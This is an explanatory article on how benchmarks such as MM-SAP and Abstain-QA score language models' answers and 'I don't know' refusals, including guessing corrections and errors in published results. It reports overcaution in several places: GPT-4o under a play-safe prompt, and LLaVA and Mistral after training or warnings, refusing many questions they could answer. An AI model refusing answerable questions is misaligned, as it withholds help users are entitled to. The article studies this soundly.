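# Measuring whether a model knows what it knows: correct answers and refusals in multiple-choice tests

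## Knowing, not knowing and refusing

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Researchers often measure what a model knows with a multiple-choice test, in which the model picks an answer and a script checks it against the answer key. Some tests add a choice such as "I don't know", which lets the model decline. Researchers study these refusals to find out whether a model knows what it knows. If it does, it should answer the questions it would get right and refuse the rest. Many papers call this kind of refusal abstention. It means declining for lack of knowledge, not turning down harmful requests.

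One example is the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The answer key lists Sugeno as correct. With only these four options, a wrong pick shows that the model didn't know the answer, and a right pick is decent evidence that it did. If the test adds "I don't know" as a fifth option, picking it earns no mark, so accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer.

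Suppose two models each answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly. The first answers every question and gets 60 wrong. The second answers 45, gets 5 of those wrong and refuses the other 55. If the tester had insisted on an answer to those 55, it would have got 35 right. Ignoring lucky guesses, the first model knows 40 answers and the second knows 75, but both have an accuracy of 40%.

A model's accuracy can fall without any loss of knowledge when it is allowed to refuse. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 four-option questions of the Rosenblatt Award type, and it got 63.7% right. They then ran the same questions with a refusal option and a prompt that advised playing safe and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o now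 got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and refused 56.6%, so its accuracy more than halved. At least 337 questions that it had answered correctly in the first run were not answered correctly in the second. At most 134 of these were wrong answers, so GPT-4o refused at least 203 questions that it had answered correctly when it had to choose.

### The four states

To distinguish ignorance from caution, we need to know whether the model refused to answer each question and whether its forced answer, the one it gives when it isn't allowed to refuse, would be correct. These two facts define four states.

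| | Forced answer would be right | Forced answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Known known. Asked for the capital of Germany, the model picks Berlin. | Unknown unknown. Asked what a room in a photograph smells of, the model picks "fresh coffee". |
| Model refuses | Unknown known. Asked who received the Rosenblatt Award, the model picks "I don't know"; made to choose, it picks Sugeno. | Known unknown. Asked to name a landmark in a photograph, the model picks "I don't know"; made to choose, it picks the wrong name. |

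In each name, the second word shows whether the model has the answer, and the first shows whether its decision to answer or refuse was right. A model that knew what it knew would produce only known knowns and known unknowns. An unknown unknown is a wrong answer, and an unknown known is a refusal when the model had the right answer.

The tester can tell from the model's answer whether it knew the correct option, unless it refused to answer. In that case, the tester has to ask the question again with the refusal option removed.

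Inferring a model's state from its answers assumes that the refusal option does not change which answer the model would give, and this is only roughly true. In the GPT-4o experiment, the option picked in the first run was still the strongest of the four real options in 82.0% of the trials with refusal available. *Second Guess* (2026) uses this instability to define refusal. It asks a small model a four-option question, asks again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position, and counts any change of answer as a refusal, even a change from one real option to another.

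### Two kinds of unknown

*MM-SAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that take in images as well as text, includes both questions that no model can answer and questions that only some can. No model can tell from a photograph what a room smells of, but a model can name a landmark in a photograph if it has learned the name.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, puts a similar distinction into symbols. Let $Q_k$ be the set of question-and-answer pairs that express a piece of knowledge $k$, and let $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $a$ to the question $q$. The knowledge is a model-specific unknown if

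$$P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } (q, a) \text{ in } Q_k,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the tester picks. It is a model-agnostic unknown if $Q_k$ is empty, because no human knows the answer either. The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the definition of the model-specific unknown, so a different model can have different gaps.

For a test, a question is unanswerable if its answer doesn't follow from the information the tester has supplied. This includes some questions that have an answer, such as what a room smells like, which anyone standing in it would know. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses this criterion. Its unanswerable questions are clear in meaning but lack a single answer that can be reliably worked out from the information provided. One of them asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ without giving the value of $y$.

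A tester can label such questions before any model sees them, and refusing is correct for every model. The landmark question cannot be labeled in advance, because a model should refuse to name the landmark only if it would otherwise answer incorrectly, and only testing that model can show whether it would.

Two datasets from May 2023 used labels fixed in advance. Researchers had tested models on unanswerable questions before, but the papers behind these datasets applied to language models the four states that Donald Rumsfeld had popularized as US Secretary of Defense. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts independently judged unanswerable, such as whether we are alone in the universe. They added 2,337 answerable questions to form SelfAware.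 Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, paid crowd workers to write 3,437 questions without a definite answer and matched them with 3,447 ordinary ones. Their Known-Unknown Questions include ambiguous ones, such as the exact weight of a watermelon, which Liang and colleagues would leave out. Both teams let the models reply in free text and looked for expressions of uncertainty. On samples of 100 SelfAware questions, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 75.47%, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that were flagged with the share of flags that were right.

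The weak point of SelfAware is its answerable half. Yin and colleagues reasoned that models plausibly know the answers because they train on Wikipedia, which contains them. Yet GPT-4 got only 42.64% of the answerable questions right, and text-ada-001, a much smaller OpenAI model, got 2.48%. The scoring still counted any expression of uncertainty on these questions as a mistake, so a model lost marks for declining a question it would have got wrong. The unanswerable half does not have this defect, and when Liang and colleagues used SelfAware in 2026, they reported only how often models refused the unanswerable questions.

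### What counts as knowing

A test of what a model knows needs a definition of knowing. Under the usual definition, a model knows something if it produces the right answer when asked. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this definition to tests in which the model completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" and a correct completion counts as knowledge. The paper compares it with five definitions from philosophy, most of which demand more. One defines knowledge as a true belief that coheres with the believer's other beliefs, and another defines it as a true belief with a justification. Either would exclude a lucky guess, because a guess is neither a belief nor justified.

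A single multiple-choice answer cannot exclude luck. With four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time, and this share is the guessing floor. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its forced accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

GPT-4o's 63.7% would then correspond to real knowledge of about 52% of the questions. Guessing also inflates the number of unknown knowns. A model that knew nothing and refused everything would get a quarter of its refused questions right on a second pass, so a tester has to compare the second-pass score with the score expected from guessing. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, models got about 66% of refused questions right, when guessing would have given 50%.

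Few guesses are fully blind, though. Golden Gate is not a person, and Linus Pauling was a chemist who died in 1994. A model that can rule out those two has an even chance of picking Sugeno without having learned who received the award. The table has no cell for this partial knowledge. It treats the model as either knowing the answer or knowing nothing about it, depending on which option the model picks.

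A model's answer can also change with the wording of the prompt, which makes its knowledge harder to measure. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes a paraphrase of it with Hamburg. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts knowledge by whether a model gives the right answer under every wording, some wordings or none. The survey on knowledge boundaries matches the middle group to the unknown knowns. This use of the term is looser than the one in the table, where an unknown known always involves a refusal.

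Recent evidence makes it less clear how much wording matters in strong models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a model as knowing a fact only if it answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time. The questions ask about the fact in two directions, with two phrasings for each. For example, one direction asks where Oasis first played, and the other asks who first played at the Boardwalk club. Across 13 models, rephrasing a question without changing its direction had no significant effect. However, the tests compared distributions of scores, so rephrasing may still have changed results for individual facts, with gains and losses cancelling out. Direction did matter. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the order of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse.

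That gap disappeared when the questions came with options. Models that could not produce the answer to a reversed question could still recognise it in a list. A multiple-choice test therefore measures recognition, and a known known in such a test may be something the model could not produce without the options.

### Caution and discrimination

A model's refusals depend on two separate properties. Caution is how readily it refuses, regardless of what it knows. Discrimination is how well its refusals pick out the questions it would get wrong.

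Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. If it refuses 40 at random, it will on average lose 24 right answers and avoid 16 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answers stays at 60%. If it refuses exactly the 40 it would get wrong, its accuracy rises to 100%. The model is equally cautious in both cases, because it refuses 40% of the questions, but it discriminates better in the second. GPT-4o's refusals were closer to random. It refused 566 questions, more than the 363 it got wrong in the first run, but its accuracy on answered questions rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

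Psychologists have long made the same distinction in signal detection theory, where the two parts are called criterion and sensitivity. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates sensitivity with two imaginary models that state their confidence in each answer. Model A always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A's confidence matches its accuracy on average, but it is useless for deciding which questions to refuse, because any cut-off makes the model answer all of them or none. For Model B, a cut-off at 80% would separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.

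How cautious a respondent is depends on its cut-off, the confidence below which it refuses to answer. A badly placed cut-off can make refusal useless even when confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a respondent that reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Its confidence separates the two perfectly, but if told to refuse whenever its confidence fell below 90%, it would never refuse. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's cut-off from the confidence it had shown in the first run, when it could not refuse. At about 77% confidence, it was as likely to refuse as to answer, and this likelihood changed gradually on either side. The prompt had urged it to play safe, so the figure probably reflects the instructions as well as the model.

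Discrimination is also hard to compare between models. Servajean and Servajean point out that how well a respondent does the task limits how much information it has for judging its own answers. One model may therefore be better than another at spotting its own errors only because it is better at answering the questions.

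## Counting correct answers and correct refusals

The self-awareness score summarizes the four states as the share of questions that a model answers correctly (known knowns) plus the share that it correctly refuses (known unknowns). Wang and colleagues built MM-SAP around this score. The test has 1,150 questions about images, each with five options, one of which is a refusal.

The questions fall into three sets. The basic set has 400 questions about things such as the color of an object. Wang and colleagues took most of them from an existing dataset and wrote another 150 to make the set harder. They reason that any model trained to follow instructions about images has learned such simple concepts, so they treat all 400 questions as known. A model gets a mark on these questions only if it chooses the correct option.

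The knowledge set has 350 questions that require the model to recognize something, such as a landmark, brand, dish or work of art. A refusal on these questions also earns the mark if the model answers wrongly when forced to answer on a second pass.

The unanswerable set has 400 questions whose answers are not in the image. They ask about sounds, smells, objects that aren't in the image, events before or after it was taken, blurred details, and quantities that nobody could count from it. Each question has a refusal option and four plausible but wrong answers, so only the refusal counts as correct.

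Let $N$ be the number of questions. For question $i$, let $a_i$ be the option that the model picks, $c_i$ the correct option and $r_i$ the refusal option. The score has two parts, where $kk$ stands for known knowns and $ku$ for known unknowns:

$$\text{score}_{kk} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(a_i = c_i)$$

$$\text{score}_{ku} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(a_i = r_i) \cdot u_i$$

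$$\text{score}_{sa} = \text{score}_{kk} + \text{score}_{ku}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The factor $u_i$ is 1 if the question counts as unknown and 0 if it counts as known. It is always 0 in the basic set and 1 in the unanswerable set. In the knowledge set, it is 1 if the model's forced answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues ran each model five times, shuffling the options each time, and averaged the scores. They took the letter the model gave as its answer. For two of the models, they also tried taking the option the model assigned the highest probability, which changed the totals by only 0.13 points.

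### Two totals and their parts

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen models from 2023 and early 2024. The models' totals are of little use for judging current models, but they show how the score works. Qwen-VL-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with 75.41. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reads images, came second with 71.88. The table converts the published percentages back into numbers of questions, which aren't whole because they are averages over five runs.

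| | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly (of 400) | 252.8 | 300.0 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly (of 350) | 222.6 | 273.0 |
| Knowledge questions correctly refused (of 350) | 42.2 | 13.2 |
| Unanswerable questions refused (of 400) | 309.0 | 281.0 |
| Marks (of 1,150) | 826.6 | 867.2 |

For GPT-4V, the first two rows give a $\text{score}_{kk}$ of 41.34 and the next two give a $\text{score}_{ku}$ of 30.54, which add up to 71.88. For Qwen-VL-Max, the same two scores are 49.83 and 25.58.

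GPT-4V made 57 more correct refusals than Qwen-VL-Max, 29 of them on knowledge questions, but gave about 98 fewer correct answers, so its total was lower. Wang and colleagues still judged GPT-4V clearly better at identifying unknowns.

The gap on the knowledge questions is wider than it appears in the table, because GPT-4V had more questions it should have refused. If we assume that a wrong answer would have stayed wrong without the refusal option, GPT-4V's forced answers were wrong on about 113 knowledge questions and Qwen-VL-Max's on about 79. GPT-4V therefore refused 37% of the knowledge questions it should have refused, and Qwen-VL-Max refused 17%.

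The nine open models, whose parameters anyone can download, rarely refused knowledge questions. Seven of them answered more than 97% of them. The models also answered most of the unanswerable questions, and none refused more than about 38% of those. Their totals ranged from 44.50 to 54.97.

### When refusing pays

If only accuracy counts, a model has no reason to refuse, because a guess may earn a mark and a refusal never does. The self-awareness score changes this. Take a knowledge question on which the model's forced answer has a chance $p$ of being right. If the model answers, it earns $p$ marks on average. If it refuses, it earns the mark only when the forced answer turns out to be wrong, which gives an average of $1 - p$. Refusing therefore pays when

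$$1 - p > p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same threshold applies when the model can't tell whether the question has an answer at all. Let $a$ be the chance that it has one. Answering then earns $ap$. Refusing earns the mark if there is no answer, or if there is one and the model would have missed it:

$$(1 - a) + a(1 - p) = 1 - ap.$$

So the model should refuse whenever its overall chance of being right, $ap$, is below one half. Suppose it is 60% sure which landmark it sees, but estimates a 25% chance that the question is about something outside the picture. Its overall chance of being right is 45%, so it should refuse. The basic set is an exception because a refusal there never earns a mark, so a model that recognizes a basic question should always answer it.

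The threshold is one half because a correct refusal earns as much as a correct answer. If a correct refusal earned a share $w$ of a mark, refusing would give the higher expected score when $w(1-p) > p$, or $p < w/(1+w)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right. With half a mark for a correct refusal, a model should answer whenever that chance exceeded one third. The right value of $w$ depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and can't be derived from the idea of self-awareness.

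A knowledge question has four real options, and a model with partial knowledge may be able to rule out some of the wrong ones before it guesses, which has an odd effect on the score.

| Wrong options ruled out | Answering earns | Refusing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A model that has no idea of the answer and refuses scores 0.75 marks on average. If it learns enough to rule out two options, it averages only 0.50, whether it answers or refuses. Its expected score drops by a third even though it knows more and decides just as well. The score rises again only when the model comes close to knowing the answer. So if two models both refuse perfectly, the one with more partial knowledge may get the lower total.

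### Refusing everything

MM-SAP's score rewards a model that refuses every question without reading it, which a score for self-awareness shouldn't do. Such a model would get none of the 400 marks in the basic set but all 400 in the unanswerable set. In the knowledge set, it would get a mark for every question on which its forced answer was wrong.

How much this earns depends on what the model knows. LLaVA-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest total in MM-SAP. It answered 98.46% of the knowledge questions and got 46.06% right, so it got 52.40% wrong, or about 183 questions. It correctly refused another 5. Its forced answers were thus wrong on about 188 of the 350 questions. If it had refused everything, its score would have been

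$$100 \cdot \frac{400 + 188}{1150} \approx 51.$$

Its actual score was 44.5. Wang and colleagues did not report this baseline, but it can be calculated from their tables, again assuming that wrong answers stay wrong without the refusal option. By the same calculation, three more open models scored below their own baselines, though by little more than a point at most. The commercial models scored far above theirs. GPT-4V scored 71.88, and would have scored about 45 by refusing every question.

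The baseline is highest for the model that knows least. A model that knew none of the answers would guess about a quarter of the knowledge questions correctly on the second pass and get marks for refusing the other 262 or so. Its total would be about 58, higher than that of any of the nine open models. From the totals alone, a reader would conclude that this model knew its own limits better than those nine did.

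These figures come from the mix of questions. Unanswerable questions make up 35% of MM-SAP, but that share isn't based on anything about models or their knowledge, and changing it can change the ranking. Qwen-VL-Max beat GPT-4V by 11.8 percentage points on the basic set and 6.1 on the knowledge set, but lost by 7.0 on the unanswerable set. GPT-4V would have come first if the unanswerable set had contained 1,000 questions instead of 400 and both models had kept their rates.

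At the other extreme, a test can have no unanswerable questions, and the self-awareness score then measures little more than accuracy. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) applied MM-SAP's formulas to 2,990 questions about image quality, such as whether a picture is blurred. Every question had a correct option and an "I don't know" option, and the researchers checked every refusal with a second pass. GPT-4o got 66.9 points for correct answers and 2.4 for correct refusals, a total of 69.3. It would have earned at most 33 by refusing every question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, got 5.5 points for correct refusals but totaled only 59.6 because it answered fewer questions correctly.

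Adding correct answers to correct refusals matters when researchers use the total to show that training has made a model more self-aware. Sun and colleagues trained an open model on examples that ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. They also added components that extract features related to image quality. The total rose from 73.4 to 88.1, with 8.5 points of the gain coming from additional correct answers. The model became better at judging images, which raises the self-awareness score even if the model is no better at knowing what it knows. The increase in correct refusals, from 0.6 to 6.8 points, is better evidence that the model became more self-aware.

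A score on unanswerable questions can mislead in the opposite way, because a model can raise it just by refusing more. In December 2024, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Drawing the Line*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to decline questions it couldn't answer and tested it on several sets, including MM-SAP's unanswerable questions. One training method raised the 7-billion-parameter version's refusal rate on the MM-SAP questions from 25.5% to 75.3%. That alone would add 17 points to its total MM-SAP score. But on A-OKVQA, a set of answerable questions about images, the model's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 55.5%, and it refused 36.2% of the questions, up from none before the training.

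*Drawing the Line*, which has the same first author as MM-SAP, argues against scoring by known and unknown questions because a model's knowledge boundary is hard to establish and differs between models, making scores hard to compare fairly. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max, for example, took the same test but had different numbers of questions to refuse. The paper instead gives one mark for a correct answer, none for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. This needs no second pass, and a model scores higher on average by refusing when its chance of being correct is below one half.

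### Basic questions and lucky guesses

MM-SAP's totals also depend on the assumption that every model knows the answers to the basic questions, which the results don't support. Even Qwen-VL-Max, which did best on the basic set, failed to give the correct answer to 25% of the questions. GPT-4V failed on 36.8% and LLaVA-7b on 39.3%. Some of these failures may be due to ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

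A model therefore gets no credit for refusing a basic question that it would have got wrong. GPT-4V refused about 22 basic questions. Wang and colleagues take these refusals as a sign that its tendency to refuse keeps it from giving answers it knows. They may be right, but they didn't ask these questions again, so some of the 22 could be known unknowns. Even if all of them were, counting them would raise GPT-4V's total by only 1.9 points, and it would still be behind Qwen-VL-Max. The lack of an incentive to refuse matters more, because GPT-4V answered about 125 basic questions incorrectly and would have gained nothing by refusing them.

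The assumption does have one advantage: it lowers the score a model can get by refusing every question. If Wang and colleagues had scored the basic set like the knowledge set, LLaVA-7b would also have received marks for refusing the roughly 152 basic questions it got wrong. Its score for refusing everything would then have been about 64 instead of 51.

Another assumption is that a model knows the answer whenever it picks the correct option. When forced to answer, LLaVA-7b was right on about 46% of the knowledge questions. Correcting for blind guessing suggests that it knew only about 28% of the answers, or 99, and would have guessed another 63 correctly. The score counts those guesses as known knowns. Shuffling the options five times averages this luck but does not remove it.

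Lucky guesses on the second pass also lower a model's score, because the scoring method counts its refusals on those questions as mistakes and doesn't correct for luck.

Wang and colleagues also list as a limitation that the options can act as hints, so they expect multiple-choice tests to overestimate self-awareness compared with open-ended use. A listed refusal option indicates that refusing is acceptable, while a user's question normally includes no such hint.

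### The same sum on newer models

Nobody appears to have published MM-SAP results for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which does not use images. It evaluates 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 abilities grouped under awareness. One of these is knowledge of the model's own limits, which it tests with very difficult questions from GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

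Their procedure has the model answer every question, with no option to refuse. In a second round, the model must say yes or no to whether it thinks it knows how to solve the problem. The score is the share of questions on which the model was right and said yes, plus the share on which it was wrong and said no. This is the same sum as MM-SAP's, with a "no" in place of a refusal.

Because the model answers every question, the researchers can place each one in one of the four states without asking it again. But the model loses nothing by saying "no", since it has already given its answer. The "no" is a judgment about that answer, whereas a refusal is a decision not to give one. A model could be good at judging its answers and still rarely refuse in practice.

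The threshold of one half applies here too, because if the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, saying yes earns $p$ and saying no earns $1 - p$. Although the test has no unanswerable questions, difficult ones also reward a model for always saying no. A model that got 20% of them right could score 80 this way. A model that said yes or no at random would score 50 on average, however much it knew. Li and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to exceed 50 on all 15 abilities. This is weak evidence that it knows its own limits, because a model can reach 50 without any insight into its answers.

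*MMOOC* (2026) tests current models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions similar to MM-SAP's unanswerable set. The models are asked about images when the picture or the available knowledge is insufficient, or when the question rests on a false premise. On the multiple-choice questions, strong models generally scored high when the question was ambiguous or contained a false premise, but questions about uncertain spatial and physical context remained difficult. The score is the average of the model's refusal rate and a rating of how rational its refusals are. It has no counterpart to $\text{score}_{kk}$, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers a model would lose by refusing answerable questions.

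### Abstain-QA

Researchers can also score refusals only by whether a question has a correct answer among its options, without determining what the model knows. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* with Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 text-only questions. Each question has five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the Above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, so the refusal option is correct.

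The questions come from three sources. A thousand are from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and another thousand are from PopQA, which asks simple facts about people and works, such as someone's occupation or the composer of a piece. The researchers wrote the other 900 about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, because they expected models to have seen little about it. Most of these ask about ragas, which are roughly like scales. One of the unanswerable examples in the paper mistakenly lists the same raga twice, so a model could rule out both copies without knowing anything about the music.

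Madhusudhan and colleagues sort the results into what they call an answerable-unanswerable confusion matrix.

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the correct option | True positive (TP) | Not possible |
| Model picks a wrong option | False positive (FP) | False positive (FP) |
| Model refuses | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four measures use the counts of correct answers (TP), wrong answers (FP), refusals on answerable questions (FN) and refusals on unanswerable questions (TN). Answerable accuracy is TP divided by the number of answerable questions, and unanswerable accuracy is TN divided by the number of unanswerable ones. The refusal rate is (FN + TN) divided by the total number of questions. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), or accuracy on answered questions.

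GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest of the six models overall. With a plain prompt, it got these results, in percent:

| | Answerable accuracy | Unanswerable accuracy | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 91.2 | 83.6 | 45.9 |
| MMLU | 77.0 | 26.0 | 14.2 |
| Carnatic music | 48.0 | 32.8 | 20.3 |

On MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo answered most of the answerable questions correctly but picked a wrong option for nearly three quarters of the unanswerable ones. Instructing it to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 80.8% on answerable questions and 39.4% on unanswerable ones. More caution alone could not have raised both, because refusing more often never adds correct answers. On Carnatic music, the same instruction raised unanswerable accuracy to 67.1% but lowered answerable accuracy to 40.2%, so part of the improvement on unanswerable questions may be due to caution.

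Reporting the two accuracies separately is better than summing them as MM-SAP does, because a reader can see how many correct answers are lost to refusals. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on PopQA and added a warning to the prompt about the consequences of wrong answers. Unanswerable accuracy rose from 51.2% to 96.6%, and precision rose from 60.3% to 91%, but answerable accuracy fell from 84.4% to 49%. On the answerable half of the questions, the model gave 177 fewer correct answers and only 26 fewer wrong ones. Yet the average of the two accuracies, which is the closest equivalent to MM-SAP's sum, rose from 67.8 to 72.8, because the gain on the unanswerable half outweighed the loss on the answerable half.

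Abstain-QA has two weaknesses that MM-SAP avoids. The first is that it combines "I don't know" and "none of the above" into one option. A model that knows the answer and sees that it is missing picks the same option as a model that doesn't know it, so accuracy on unanswerable questions measures both what a model knows and whether it recognizes what it doesn't know. This may explain part of the high figure on PopQA, where GPT-4 Turbo knew most of the answers.

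The other weakness, which SelfAware shares, is that every refusal of an answerable question counts as an error. On the 450 answerable Carnatic questions, GPT-4 Turbo with the plain prompt gave 216 correct answers and about 199 wrong ones, and refused 35. With the warning about wrong answers, it gave 192 correct answers and 181 wrong ones, and refused 77. On balance, the 42 additional refusals replaced 24 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. The matrix counts all 42 as false negatives. MM-SAP's second pass, which forces an answer, would have given credit for the refusals where that answer was wrong, probably around 18.

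## Asking again without the refusal option

A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the answer or is withholding it, and the same is true of students in exams. Medical schools in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the UK use tests in which students can choose a question mark instead of an answer. According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, students who dislike risk tend to choose it even when they have partial knowledge.

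A second pass is meant to show whether the model knew the answer to a question it refused. In MM-SAP, only the 350 knowledge questions need one, because Wang and colleagues decide in advance whether each of the others counts as known or unknown. When a model refuses a knowledge question, the tester deletes the refusal option and makes the model choose among the remaining four. The refusal earns a mark only if that choice is wrong.

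The scoring formula counts anything other than the correct letter as a wrong answer, so a model that still declined to choose on the second pass would earn the mark, just as if it had chosen a wrong letter.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also repeats only the refused questions, but it uses free-form answers, where a blind guess is hardly ever right. In multiple choice, lucky guesses complicate the results.

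### What GPT-4V and InfMLLM refused

The next table compares GPT-4V with InfMLLM-7b, a small open model that refused more knowledge questions than most of the other open models. The counts were calculated from the percentages that Wang and colleagues published, and the ratios, ranges and corrections for guessing were calculated from those counts. None of these figures appear in the paper.

| | GPT-4V right | GPT-4V wrong | InfMLLM right | InfMLLM wrong |
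|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 222.6 | 70.8 | 161.6 | 163.4 |
| Refused, then forced | 14.4 | 42.2 | 10.6 | 14.4 |

GPT-4V was right on 76% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 26% of those it first refused and then had to answer. For InfMLLM, the figures were 50% and 42%. If GPT-4V had chosen its 56.6 refusals at random, it would have got about 38 of those questions right when forced to answer, but it got only 14. InfMLLM refused 25 questions and got about 11 right on the second pass, compared with about 12 if it had refused at random.

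An odds ratio expresses the same contrast in one number. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For GPT-4V, they were 222.6/70.8, or 3.1, on answered questions and 14.4/42.2, or 0.34, on refused ones:

$$\frac{222.6 / 70.8}{14.4 / 42.2} \approx 9.$$

For InfMLLM, the ratio is about 1.3. The ratio would be 1 if refusals were unrelated to knowledge, so InfMLLM's refusals are only weakly related to what it knows. The counts are small, but large enough to distinguish the two models. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 18 for GPT-4V and about 0.6 to 3 for InfMLLM.

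The difference also appears when the models refuse more. Wang and colleagues reran three models with a prompt that told them to reply "Sorry, I can't help with it" if they didn't know the answer. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4V lost about 15 correct answers and gained about 17 correct refusals. If the lost answers all turned into refusals and the model's forced answers stayed the same, it refused about 32 more questions and would have got 48% of them right. That is far above the 26% for its original refusals, as one would expect from a model that first refuses the questions it is least sure of. By the same calculation, InfMLLM refused about 37 more questions and would have got 39% of them right, much the same as for its original refusals.

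### The Unknown Knowns Rate

Wang and colleagues summarize the second pass with a figure that they call the Unknown Knowns Rate. In the symbols of the self-awareness score, with $a'_i$ added for the forced answer, their printed formula is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{350} \mathbb{I}(a_i = r_i) \cdot \mathbb{I}(a'_i = c_i)}{350}.$$

The sum on top counts the refused questions that the model got right when forced. The bottom is the number of knowledge questions.

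The reported rates don't fit this formula. InfMLLM's rate is 42.47%, which would be 149 of the 350 questions, but it refused only 25. Even if it had known the answers to all 25, its rate would have been only 7.1%. The rates do fit if the divisor is the number of refusals. For InfMLLM, 10.6 out of 25 is 42.4%. For GPT-4V, 14.4 out of 56.6 is 25.4%, close to the reported 26.19%. The small gap could arise if the researchers calculated a rate for each of the five runs and averaged them.

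The choice of denominator changes which model looks better. Dividing the number of refused questions a model could get right by 350 gives about 3% for InfMLLM and 4% for GPT-4V, but GPT-4V looks worse only because it refused more than twice as often. Dividing by the number of refusals instead gives the share of a model's refusals that fell on such questions.

### Correcting for guessing

Wang and colleagues conclude from InfMLLM's score of 42.47% that the model knew the answers to nearly half of the questions it refused. They don't account for random guessing, which would average 25% on the second pass.

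If $s$ is the forced score on the refused questions, solving the guessing formula $s = k + (1-k)/4$ gives the share $k$ of them that the model knew:

$$k = \frac{4s - 1}{3}.$$

For InfMLLM, $k$ is 23%, which means it knew the answers to an estimated 6 of the 25 questions it refused. For GPT-4V, $k$ is less than 2%, or under one question out of 57. By the same calculation, InfMLLM knew 33% of the questions it answered and GPT-4V knew 68%.

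| | Refused | Right when forced | Known, after correction | 95% range for share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfMLLM-7b | 25.0 | 42.47% | 23% | 1% to 49% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 28.4 | 32.10% | 9% | 0% to 34% |
| GPT-4V | 56.6 | 26.19% | 2% | 0% to 19% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 10.8 | 14.27% | below zero | 0% to 25% |

The correction also affects the score. GPT-4V got no credit for about 14 refusals where its forced answer was right, even though nearly all of those answers were probably guesses. Crediting those refusals would raise its total self-awareness score by about 1.2 points.

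The published results for Qwen-VL-Max contain an error. Wang and colleagues credit the model with 13.2 correct refusals on the knowledge questions but report only 10.8 refusals in all. If the second-pass rate of 14.27% is right, about 9.3 of those refusals were correct. The model would then have refused 12% of the knowledge questions it should have refused, rather than the 17% implied by the published score. Its total would drop by about 0.3 points but still be the highest. The results for Qwen-VL-Chat have the same problem, listing 5 correct refusals but only 1 refusal in all.

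### How much weight the correction can bear

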